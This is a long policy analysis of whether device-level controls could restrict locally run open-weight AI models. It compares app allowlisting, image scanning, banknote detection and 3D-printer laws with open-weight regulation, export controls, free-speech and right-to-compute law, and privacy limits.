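Apple wanted to keep malicious apps off the phone. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs only code signed with a certificate from Apple, according to Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*. Apple verifies each developer's identity before issuing the certificate. Outside the European Union, people must also get their apps from the App Store, which requires every app to pass automated and human review, according to Apple's *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS*.

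The iPhone blocks software by default unless Apple has approved it, and this control has lasted far better than the allowlists that Australian government agencies struggled to maintain. Apple reviews each app once for all iPhone owners, while every agency had to keep its own list. iPhone owners also have no administrator rights, so there are no exemptions to grant when staff complain. And because Apple designs the chip, the start-up software and the operating system, each stage can check the next before running it. People have found flaws that let them run unapproved software, but Apple can fix them in an update.

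These controls don't keep local models off the iPhone, because Apple approves apps that run them. The App Store listing *PocketPal AI* describes a free 46-megabyte app, far too small to contain a useful language model. The user searches Hugging Face from inside the app, downloads weights in the GGUF format and chats with the model offline. *Locally AI* (Willison, 2025) describes another such app, which runs Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Apple reviews the app, but the user downloads the weights afterwards as data, as they could on an office laptop with an approved runtime.

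Apple could change this by removing such apps, or by accepting only those that come with a model it has reviewed. Either would probably be the strongest control on local models possible on a consumer device, and Apple could make the decision alone. But it would cover only the small models that fit on a phone, and many iPhone owners also have a computer they could use instead.

### Android's check on developers

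Android phones have traditionally let people install apps from anywhere (sideloading). On phones that Google certifies, it is now changing the normal way of installing an app so that it will work only if a developer with a verified identity has registered the app. Frey (2025), a Google vice-president, says in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* that the aim is to stop scammers who return under a new name whenever Google removes their last app. Frey compares the rule to an airport ID check, which is separate from the bag search, because Google will know who the developer is but will not review what the app contains.

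Android's developer verification rule took effect on September 30, 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, for apps from seven stores. Google's *Android developer verification* lists the stores as Google's own and those of Samsung, Honor, Oppo, Transsion, vivo and Xiaomi. The rule starts to expand worldwide in January 2027, first to apps from the same seven stores and then, over several months, to apps from every other source, according to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026). Developers have already registered apps that make up over 99% of Android installs. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without paying a fee or showing a government ID.

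Two months is too short to tell whether the rule reduces fraud. Google's main evidence for the rule is an analysis that found over 50 times more malware from sideloaded sources on the internet than from apps in Google Play. The analysis doesn't measure how much of that malware an identity check would remove. The 99% figure may also be misleading, because scammers' apps are presumably more common in the remaining 1%.

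Owners can opt out by turning on a setting, restarting the phone and waiting 24 hours, after which they can allow unregistered apps for a week or indefinitely (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). The wait is a clever way to interrupt scammers, who rely on pressing victims to install something at once. But it delays someone who wants an unregistered model runtime by only a day, and only once. They may not need to wait at all, because the runtime's developer can register it like any other app.

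Even this mild rule met strong opposition. In a poll of Android Authority's readers, who are phone enthusiasts and not typical owners, 82% called the opt-out process overkill or said it made Android less open. The Keep Android Open campaign objects that Google is changing phones people have already bought, and says the change irrevocably blocks their right to choose software. That is an overstatement, since owners can opt out. But a small developer who refuses to register will still lose most potential users, because few people will wait a day for an app they have never tried.

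### Smart App Control on Windows

Smart App Control is Microsoft's attempt to bring some of this protection to home computers. When someone starts a program, Windows first checks it with a Microsoft service that predicts whether it is safe. According to Microsoft's *Smart App Control Frequently Asked Questions*, Windows runs programs predicted to be safe and blocks those predicted to be malicious or unwanted. If the service can't make a confident prediction, Windows runs the program only if it has a valid signature.

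*Smart App Control* (2026), a technical blog post, explains that the Windows feature of that name starts in an evaluation mode, in which Windows monitors how the owner uses the computer. The feature then turns itself on if the owner seems a good candidate, and off for developers and others whose work it would keep interrupting. This exempts many of the people most likely to run a local model, as employers' allowlists often do.

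The feature makes mistakes with ordinary software too. Tomashevich reported on a Microsoft help forum in December 2025 that it had blocked Microsoft's own Office installer (*Windows Smart App Control blocking Windows Office 365 offline installer*). Tomashevich turned it off to install Office, then found that turning it back on would mean reinstalling Windows. Microsoft removed the need to reinstall in 2026, according to release notes quoted in *Turn On or Off Smart App Control in Windows 11*, and anyone with administrator rights can now turn the feature on and off in the settings.

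That change is sensible for security, since people who turn the feature off to run one installer can now turn it on again. It also confirms that the device's owner decides whether the feature runs. Microsoft does not appear to have published how much malware the feature stops. Like other reputation checks, the feature would allow popular model runtimes.

Apple controls the whole phone, so an iPhone owner can't easily get round its allowlist. But most observers would probably agree that hundreds of millions of people accept the allowlist because the App Store has nearly everything they want.

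 A phone that refused programs its owner wanted every week would be much harder to sell.

### Apple's plan to scan photos

In August 2021 Apple announced a control designed to find known images of child sexual abuse among photos uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service, without looking through everyone else's photos. The iPhone would compute a code for each photo before uploading it and compare the code with a list derived from child protection organisations' databases. Unlike a cryptographic hash, this code was meant to stay the same when somebody resized or lightly edited the photo.

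One match would not have exposed anyone. Apple's *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (2021) set a threshold of 30 matches, below which Apple could not read the results. Above it, an employee would check the matching images before Apple reported the account. The review assumed that the system might wrongly match one photo in a million. For someone with 20,000 photos, the chance of at least one false match is then:

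1 − (1 − 0.000001)²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

If one match were enough, a billion such accounts would produce about 20 million false reports. The chance of 30 accidental matches in one account is practically zero, and Apple estimated the risk of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion a year. The calculation assumes that false matches happen by accident and independently of each other, but within two weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted a version of the matching software from Apple's operating system and produced different images with the same code. Apple replied that this was not the final version and that a second check on its servers would catch such images.

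The main objection from security researchers and civil liberties groups was that once phones could search for one kind of forbidden image, governments would demand searches for others, such as political material. Apple promised to refuse such demands. It paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, before scanning anyone's photos. In a 2023 letter to a child safety group, Apple itself warned that such scanning could lead to wider surveillance.

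Apple kept a related feature, Communication Safety, which detects nudity in pictures that children send or receive. The phone blurs the picture and warns the child, but reports nothing to Apple. So people have accepted software that inspects images on a phone for the benefit of the family that owns it, but they objected to software that could report the owner.

The 30-match threshold would not help a control on AI models. People who collect abuse images often have many, but someone can misuse AI with only one model, so the device would have to act on a single match.

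### China's Green Dam

In May 2009 China's industry ministry told manufacturers that every personal computer sold in the country from July 1 had to come with a filtering program called Green Dam Youth Escort. The stated aim was to protect children from pornography. The program blocked listed websites, searched text for forbidden phrases, and looked for naked people by detecting large areas of skin colour. Chinese users reported that it blocked pictures of Garfield, the orange cartoon cat.

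Wolchok, Yao and Halderman, computer scientists at the University of Michigan, examined the program in *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System* (2009). In less than a day of testing, they found flaws that would let any website the user visited take control of the computer. They also found political phrases in the text filter, including terms related to the banned religious movement Falun Gong, and blocklists that seemed to come from an American company's filter. Putting this program on every new computer in China would have left tens of millions of machines open to the same attacks.

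Chinese internet users, foreign manufacturers and the US government all objected. The ministry postponed the rule on June 30, the day before the deadline. In August the minister said the program would be optional for home users, but that schools, internet cafés and other public places, which unlike most homes have an administrator, would still use it. By mid-2010 Chinese media were reporting that the project had run short of money, and the requirement for home computers never returned.

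Green Dam was bad software on an impossible schedule, so its failure doesn't prove that a careful version would fail. The Chinese government could also do without it, because it already filtered the internet through the country's network operators. A government worried about local models has no such fallback, because a model can run without the network once it has been downloaded.

### Banknotes

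Many colour copiers refuse to copy a banknote, and some image editors refuse to open a scan of one. Central banks wanted this because cheap scanners and printers were making it possible to counterfeit money without a printing press. A group of about thirty central banks developed detection software and supplied it to manufacturers, who adopted it voluntarily. In early 2004 Adobe acknowledged that it had put the banks' software into Photoshop.

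Copiers detect banknotes by marks printed on them. In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, described a pattern of five small circles that stops some copiers from copying a banknote. Banknotes in many currencies carry the pattern. Steven Murdoch, also at Cambridge, later found that image software uses a different method, which the central banks have kept secret.

The system is still in use after more than twenty years, and most people never notice it. Its effect on counterfeiting is hard to establish because central banks were improving the notes' other security features over the same period and do not seem to have published a separate estimate. Some free image editors have never included the detector. The system probably stops office workers who try to copy a note on impulse, but not professional forgers with other equipment.

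Banknotes are unusually easy for devices to recognize, for two reasons. Central banks design the notes, so they can add a machine-readable mark and keep it in the next series. A forger's copy also has to look like the real note, which limits how much the forger can change. Someone who retrains a model doesn't have this constraint, because the new model only has to work, not resemble the original.

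### Guns from 3D printers

The newest attempt concerns 3D printers, which build solid objects from digital designs and can be used to make guns without serial numbers. American police sent federal authorities nearly 27,500 privately made guns from crimes in 2023, up from about 1,600 in 2017, according to ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026). The number of those made with 3D printers is unknown.

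New York acted first, in a budget bill that became law on May 27, 2026 (LegiScan, *NY S09005*, 2026). 3D printers sold in the state would have to check each design and refuse to print a gun or certain gun parts. Under *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA* (Public.Law), a group of experts has a year to recommend standards, and a state agency then has nine months to write the rules. The agency may also build a restricted library of gun designs, including scans of seized weapons, for companies that develop detectors. If the experts decide that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state does not have to write any rules until they decide that it is.

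California's law, which the governor signed on September 26, has an even larger escape clause. An earlier version would have banned the sale of printers without blocking technology from December 2029 and made it a crime to disable the technology in order to make guns. Legislators dropped both the date and the crime, as the successive versions reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) show. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), requires the state's justice department to check every quarter whether ASTM International, a private standards body, has published a standard showing that blocking is feasible. If it has, the department gets up to two years to write its own requirements, and the sales ban starts a year later. Even if a standard appeared just before the first check, due by July 2027, the ban could start as late as July 2030. If there is no standard by July 2029, the department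 can stop checking.

Moms Demand Action welcomed the bill as groundbreaking in *LEADING THE WAY* (2026). Stevenson (2026), a trade journalist who opposes such laws, confidently predicts in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* that the condition will leave the law without effect, because gun parts often have the same shapes as harmless parts and ASTM will never be able to write the standard. A representative of Physna told the Associated Press that software for comparing shapes is mature and ready for this use, but Physna sells such software and would benefit if the states agreed. Perhaps the most telling view comes from Bill Decker, who said that "it's not going to work" even though the Association of 3D Printing, which he chairs, supports the legislation.

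The digital rights group EFF argues that a banknote has a specific design, while a gun can be any design that performs a few simple mechanical functions. A detector loose enough to catch new designs would also reject more lawful prints. EFF adds that people who want to print guns can build a printer from widely available parts. The laws cover sales, so they also would not affect most of the more than three million printers that people already own worldwide.

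### The cases on four points

| Control | Is the target narrow and stable? | Makers who must cooperate | Can owners change the software? | Lawful use blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone app approval | No, but Apple blocks everything it hasn't approved | One | Rarely | Some, mostly unusual apps |
| Android verification | No, it checks developers | Google and a few phone makers | Yes, after a day's wait | Little |
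| Smart App Control | No, malware keeps changing | One | Yes, in the settings | Some, mostly unsigned programs |
| Apple's photo scanning | Yes, known images | One | Rarely, but they could avoid iCloud Photos | Almost none by design |
| Green Dam | No | Every PC maker selling in China | Yes | A lot |
| Banknote detection | Yes | A few makers of copiers and image software | Rarely on copiers, easily on computers | Very little |
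| 3D printer rules | No | Many, plus people who build their own | Often | Unknown, probably more as detection gets stricter |

Apple's photo scanning had the best combination of answers and still failed, so the four points are not enough to predict success, partly because they leave out whether owners trust the control. They do help explain why the two lasting restrictions survived. Banknote detection needs little power over the device because its target is so specific and almost nobody misses what it blocks. The iPhone's allowlist has no specific target, but Apple's nearly complete power over the phone compensates for that. Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining had a narrow target and a single manufacturer, but the company's own signed driver let owners remove most of it.

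### Where local models fit

A model made only to produce child abuse images is the AI model most like a banknote, because blocking it would not affect any lawful private user. But central banks want machines to recognise their notes, while the people who make these models want to keep them hidden. General-purpose models are even less like banknotes, because they change and most of their uses are lawful.

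Controls on local models look more promising in that fewer manufacturers would have to adopt them. Apple and Google supply the operating systems of nearly all phones, and Microsoft and Apple supply those of most home computers. If these three companies adopted a rule, it would reach far more people than any employer's policy, and they could send it out in an ordinary update without waiting for people to buy new devices. But the rule would not cover computers that run Linux, a free operating system that anyone can modify. Linux is popular with the developers who run local models, and no manufacturer could make its users keep a check they didn't want.

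Phones and computers differ most in what owners can change. A phone maker could block model runtimes with the signing system it already has. On a Windows computer, the owner is normally the administrator, and people buy these computers partly because they can write and install their own programs. To block models effectively, Microsoft would have to take that freedom away from everyone, including people who have never heard of open-weight models. Apple never had to take it away from iPhone owners because they accepted the restriction when they bought the phone.

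The printer laws face nearly the same problem as controls on local models, because both involve a general-purpose machine, files that anyone can alter, and an owner who wants the result. But a printer can at least check the design of an object before making it, and a working gun must have certain parts. Someone may later use a model to write a phishing email or attack a hospital, but its weights file contains no comparable plan of either.

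## Could a government require such controls on every device?

No government appears to have proposed controlling local inference on privately owned devices. American politicians and companies argued about open-weight models for much of 2026, but their proposals concerned who may publish, host or buy the models. A rule covering every device would be harder to pass and enforce. In the United States it would face challenges under free speech and privacy law, and people in any country could avoid it by using software from abroad or building their own.

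### The dispute over open weights

The argument grew heated in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, which approached the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). A White House official accused Moonshot of training its model on a competitor's answers without permission, a form of distillation. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the Treasury secretary threatened sanctions against Chinese developers. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would in effect have stopped American companies from using their models without a licence. It still had not done so by mid-October, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight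 Models* (2026).

More than 200 companies and organisations signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Microsoft published on July 24. They accept that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose "premature restrictions on open models", which they expect to stifle competition or drive innovation overseas. They also argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

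The signatories include Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Intel and AMD, as well as Ollama and LM Studio. A government that wanted a control in the operating system, the chip or the runtime would therefore need help from companies that have publicly asked it not to restrict open models. Apple and Anthropic did not sign.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a different position in a post on Anthropic's website. He denied that the company had ever called for a ban on open-weight models, and argued that stopping American businesses from using them would not prevent cyberattacks or biological attacks, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He wants mandatory safety testing before release for all models, open or closed, except less capable ones. He also disputes the letter's claim about defenders. In biology, he worries that an attacker with a capable model could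 act quickly, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute.

Anthropic sells closed models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that such companies stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, see a risk that safety rules will entrench the largest companies. But Amodei's point about bad actors holds whatever the motive, and it also applies to endpoint controls, since the organisations that install them are mostly legitimate businesses too.

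### Can a ban work after the weights are public?

*US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that testing does little good if people can go on using a model that fails, so the government should ban such models and enforce the ban against intermediaries. The usual objection, which MacCarthy quotes from the reporter Tony Peng, is that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy replies that people still have to download the weights from a site such as Hugging Face, or run them on servers from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that American law reaches all of these companies.

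MacCarthy doesn't expect a ban to stop everyone. Governments ban guns and child abuse images even though some people break those laws, and a ban would at least make a dangerous model unattractive to ordinary companies. MacCarthy worries most about servers, developers and customers outside American jurisdiction, and proposes cooperating with other countries, especially China, to address this.

This is a good argument for very large models, because few people own the hardware to run them, but it is much weaker for small ones. Someone who has downloaded a small model no longer needs Hugging Face or a cloud company, and can give copies to other people. Removing a model from one site may not even stop new downloads. *AI Goes Off the Grid* (2025), a review of how local models affect regulation, describes a model trained on posts from a notoriously hateful internet forum. Hugging Face quickly took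 it down, but people could still download it elsewhere.

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, argues more narrowly that a state could stop companies from using or hosting such models, although individuals could still run them. MacCarthy would probably accept most of this, but emphasizes more how much a ban would inconvenience those individuals.

### The House investigation

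Two US House committees spent seven months examining a narrower problem, American companies' reliance on Chinese models. They started with Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. In July, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) announced that they had added the delivery company DoorDash.

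Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republicans who chair the committees, released their report on November 20 (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). Its recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). Neither restriction would stop Airbnb from using a Chinese model for ordinary customer service, or a private person from running one at home.

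The chairmen mainly compare the models to telecoms equipment from two Chinese companies, Huawei and ZTE. In the foreword to their report, published by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), they recall that Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment from American networks. They expect models to be harder to find than the equipment, because a company can download a model once, then adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

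The companies' answers support this concern. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, and that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid any Chinese developer, so a government tracking only spending would have seen almost no sign of the models.

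The chairmen acknowledge that there are good reasons to use open-weight models. A Lawfare article describes a company that used one on its own servers to investigate a break-in. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and the company's sensitive data never left the company. The article opposes an outright ban on foreign open-weight models.

### Laws that come closest to private devices

Several American bills are much tougher than the House recommendations, but none requires controls on private devices. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would forbid anyone from developing or deploying AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, with up to 20 years in prison for violations. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission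 to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that AI labs would have to give the agency full access to their data centres. A person who ran a banned system at home might count as deploying it, but the sponsors' summary contains no plan for finding that person's computer.

Another Senate bill, S. 2938, avoids this ambiguity. Its text on congress.wiki defines deployment as something a developer does, such as selling a system or releasing it as open source. The bill would therefore regulate the release of a model, not what a user later does with a copy.

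Britain has gone further for one kind of model. Once section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is in force, its ban on models made to create child sexual abuse images will cover a file on a private laptop. But the police will still have to find the file, and the section does not require the laptop to search for it. Companies that host other people's files are protected from prosecution if they did not know about such a model and promptly remove it or disable access once they do. So even for a model with no lawful private use, Parliament relied on punishing the owner and giving the host an incentive to remove the file.

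### Why the proposals target companies

Governments can find a company, inspect its records and threaten to take away something it values. The quickest example in 2026 involved two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use either one (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide.

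One order to Anthropic was enough because every user depended on its servers. To do the same to a downloaded model, the government would have to reach every computer with a copy. It could fine the owners, but it would first have to identify them, and most would have done nothing harmful.

Companies that host or use open-weight models fall between these cases. They may have many copies, but they also have contracts, customers and staff who might report a violation. The threat of losing its licence gives a bank a strong reason to remove a banned model, but that threat doesn't apply to a criminal group, which can run the model on its own hardware.

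### What a device control could prove to a government

Device controls could still help a government check whether its own agencies and contractors obey a ban. The United States already has such a ban in section 1532 of its defence act for 2026 (the NDAA). The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* explains that the section bars the Defense Department from using or buying AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, and other developers tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

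The section applies to devices as well as purchases. According to an Emerging Technology Observatory summary, the department had 30 days to issue guidance for excluding and removing the banned AI from its systems and devices. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) notes that the ban extends to contractors. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* describes it as covering their work on defence and intelligence contracts, so their other business may fall outside it.

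Suppose a contractor with 5,000 laptops wants to show that nobody uses DeepSeek on a defence project. It could allow only approved runtimes, search the disks for model weights, and log blocked programs. An auditor could then check the settings and inspect a sample of laptops. This would be better evidence than a signed promise. It would not prove that no copy existed, because a search by name would miss a renamed model.

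The larger gap is on servers. Airbnb runs its customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, and IANS reports that one of them summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. A search of Airbnb's laptops would probably find no trace of these models. The House chairmen also recommend an AI bill of materials, a list of the models and other AI components in a product. It could cover servers and purchased software, but it would depend on each supplier knowing and disclosing what it had used.

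The government would need the right to inspect contractors, because it could not rely on their own reports alone. Some Australian agencies overstated their compliance with allowlisting rules, and a contractor could lose money by admitting a failure. The government would also have to track exceptions, because the defence secretary can grant waivers for research, security testing and other purposes.

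Contractors have a reason to cooperate because they want to keep their contracts, so endpoint controls are much better suited to enforcing contractors' compliance than to enforcing a rule for every home. But controlling contractors' devices does little to prevent misuse. The House report's foreword describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese security-testing tool with a DeepSeek model. Removing DeepSeek from every American contractor's laptop would not have affected that attacker.

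### Free speech

A universal mandate in the United States would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Lawyers disagree about whether the amendment covers model weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly instruct a machine. The Abundance Institute (2024), which favours open models, told the government that the First Amendment limits its power over their publication and use.

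A device mandate would restrict the use of model weights, so Rozenshtein's argument about distribution would not settle whether a government could impose one. Someone who runs a model to draft a political leaflet could argue that the government had blocked a tool for writing, even if the weights are not speech. The government would reply that it was regulating a dangerous machine and that the person could write the leaflet some other way.

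Courts have not decided this. In mid-2026 Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, was looking for cases that could establish that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression. In his remarks, which appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, he treats the question as open and expects the courts to settle it.

Device makers might object that the mandate would violate their own free speech rights by ordering them to write and install software. Apple raised a similar objection in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way and dropped the case before the court ruled on the objection.

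### Right-to-compute laws

Some American states have considered laws that would make a device mandate harder to defend. Montana passed the first in April 2025. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* supports such laws. It explains that under them, any state restriction on the lawful use or ownership of computing resources, including software and machine learning, must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to serve a compelling government interest.

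Preventing a catastrophic attack would surely count as a compelling interest. The preamble to the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* mentions fears that some uses of powerful computing could endanger public health and safety. Narrow tailoring would be the problem, because a device can't reliably distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. A rule against models made only to generate child abuse images would have a much better chance of being upheld.

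State Policy Network's *Right to Compute Explained*, which supports these laws, presents them as a defence against limits on open-source models and predicts more calls to limit which computers people may own. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill that state legislators can copy, contains a similar test. According to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US*, lawmakers in New Hampshire, Ohio and South Dakota considered similar measures, while one in Idaho failed in committee.

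New Hampshire's right-to-compute bill did not become law in 2026, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) lists it as sent for further study. The bill derives the right to compute from property, free expression and privacy rights in the state constitution, according to the text in New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Compare Changes* (2026).

These laws would be a real obstacle to a state that wanted to copy the 3D printer rules for AI models, but they would not stop Congress, because a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. A state legislature can also repeal its own statute, which is presumably one reason the New Hampshire bill invokes the constitution.

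### Privacy

How much a device mandate would intrude on privacy depends on what the control reports. British law limits when officers can search a device, even for child abuse images. According to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, customs officers can make someone unlock a phone for inspection only at the border, and only if they reasonably suspect that it holds such material. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone.

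A program that looked for weights on every computer and reported them to the government would search the computers of millions of people who weren't suspected of anything. A program that blocked the model and reported nothing would be easier to defend, as Apple's feature for children's photos was. But the government couldn't tell which devices still had the program running without regular reports from people's computers or inspections of their homes, and both would raise the same privacy objection.

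### Foreign and self-built software

A law could order Microsoft, Apple and Google to put a control in their operating systems. It could not do the same for everyone who writes software, since programmers can build their own versions of Linux and of the runtime llama.cpp. A country could require a check in the versions its own companies distribute, but people could still get other versions from abroad.

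A government could make it a crime to use software without the check. That would deter many law-abiding users, but someone planning a serious attack would already be risking a much heavier sentence. *AI Goes Off the Grid* similarly argues that technical safeguards are likely to fail when users control the code. It proposes safer runtimes that users can configure and legal protection for people who act responsibly. These incentives could persuade a university or a hospital to adopt safer runtimes, but they offer nothing to a criminal.

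### Device, download site and cloud provider

A government can try to enforce a ban where people get a model, where they rent the hardware to run it, or on their own devices.

| Where the rule applies | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Download site | People who don't have the model yet and use a site that obeys the law | People who already have a copy, or get one from a foreign site or a friend |
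| Cloud provider | People who need rented chips, and customers of companies that host the model | People with enough hardware of their own, and customers of foreign providers |
| Device | Employees on managed devices, and owners who keep the maker's control switched on | Owners who replace or change the software, and people whose model runs on a server |

Speed matters most at the download site, because a popular model can have millions of downloads in a month and a few thousand private copies would be enough to keep it in circulation after a ban. Testing before release would avoid this problem for developers who submit to it. But a foreign developer could publish a model without permission, which is why both Amodei and MacCarthy want China to take part.

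The cloud provider is the best place to restrict a very large model like Kimi K3. A company that hosts the model for customers knows which model it is running and can withdraw it, as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. A company that only rents out chips may not know what its customer has loaded, but it knows who is paying and how many chips they use. A government could therefore require it to check the identity of large customers without inspecting everyone's files.

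The cloud rule hardly matters for a model that fits on a gaming computer, and the download rule stops working once people have copies. After that, only a rule on the device could stop someone from running the model. But a device rule would miss people who run the model on a home computer with an operating system they control.
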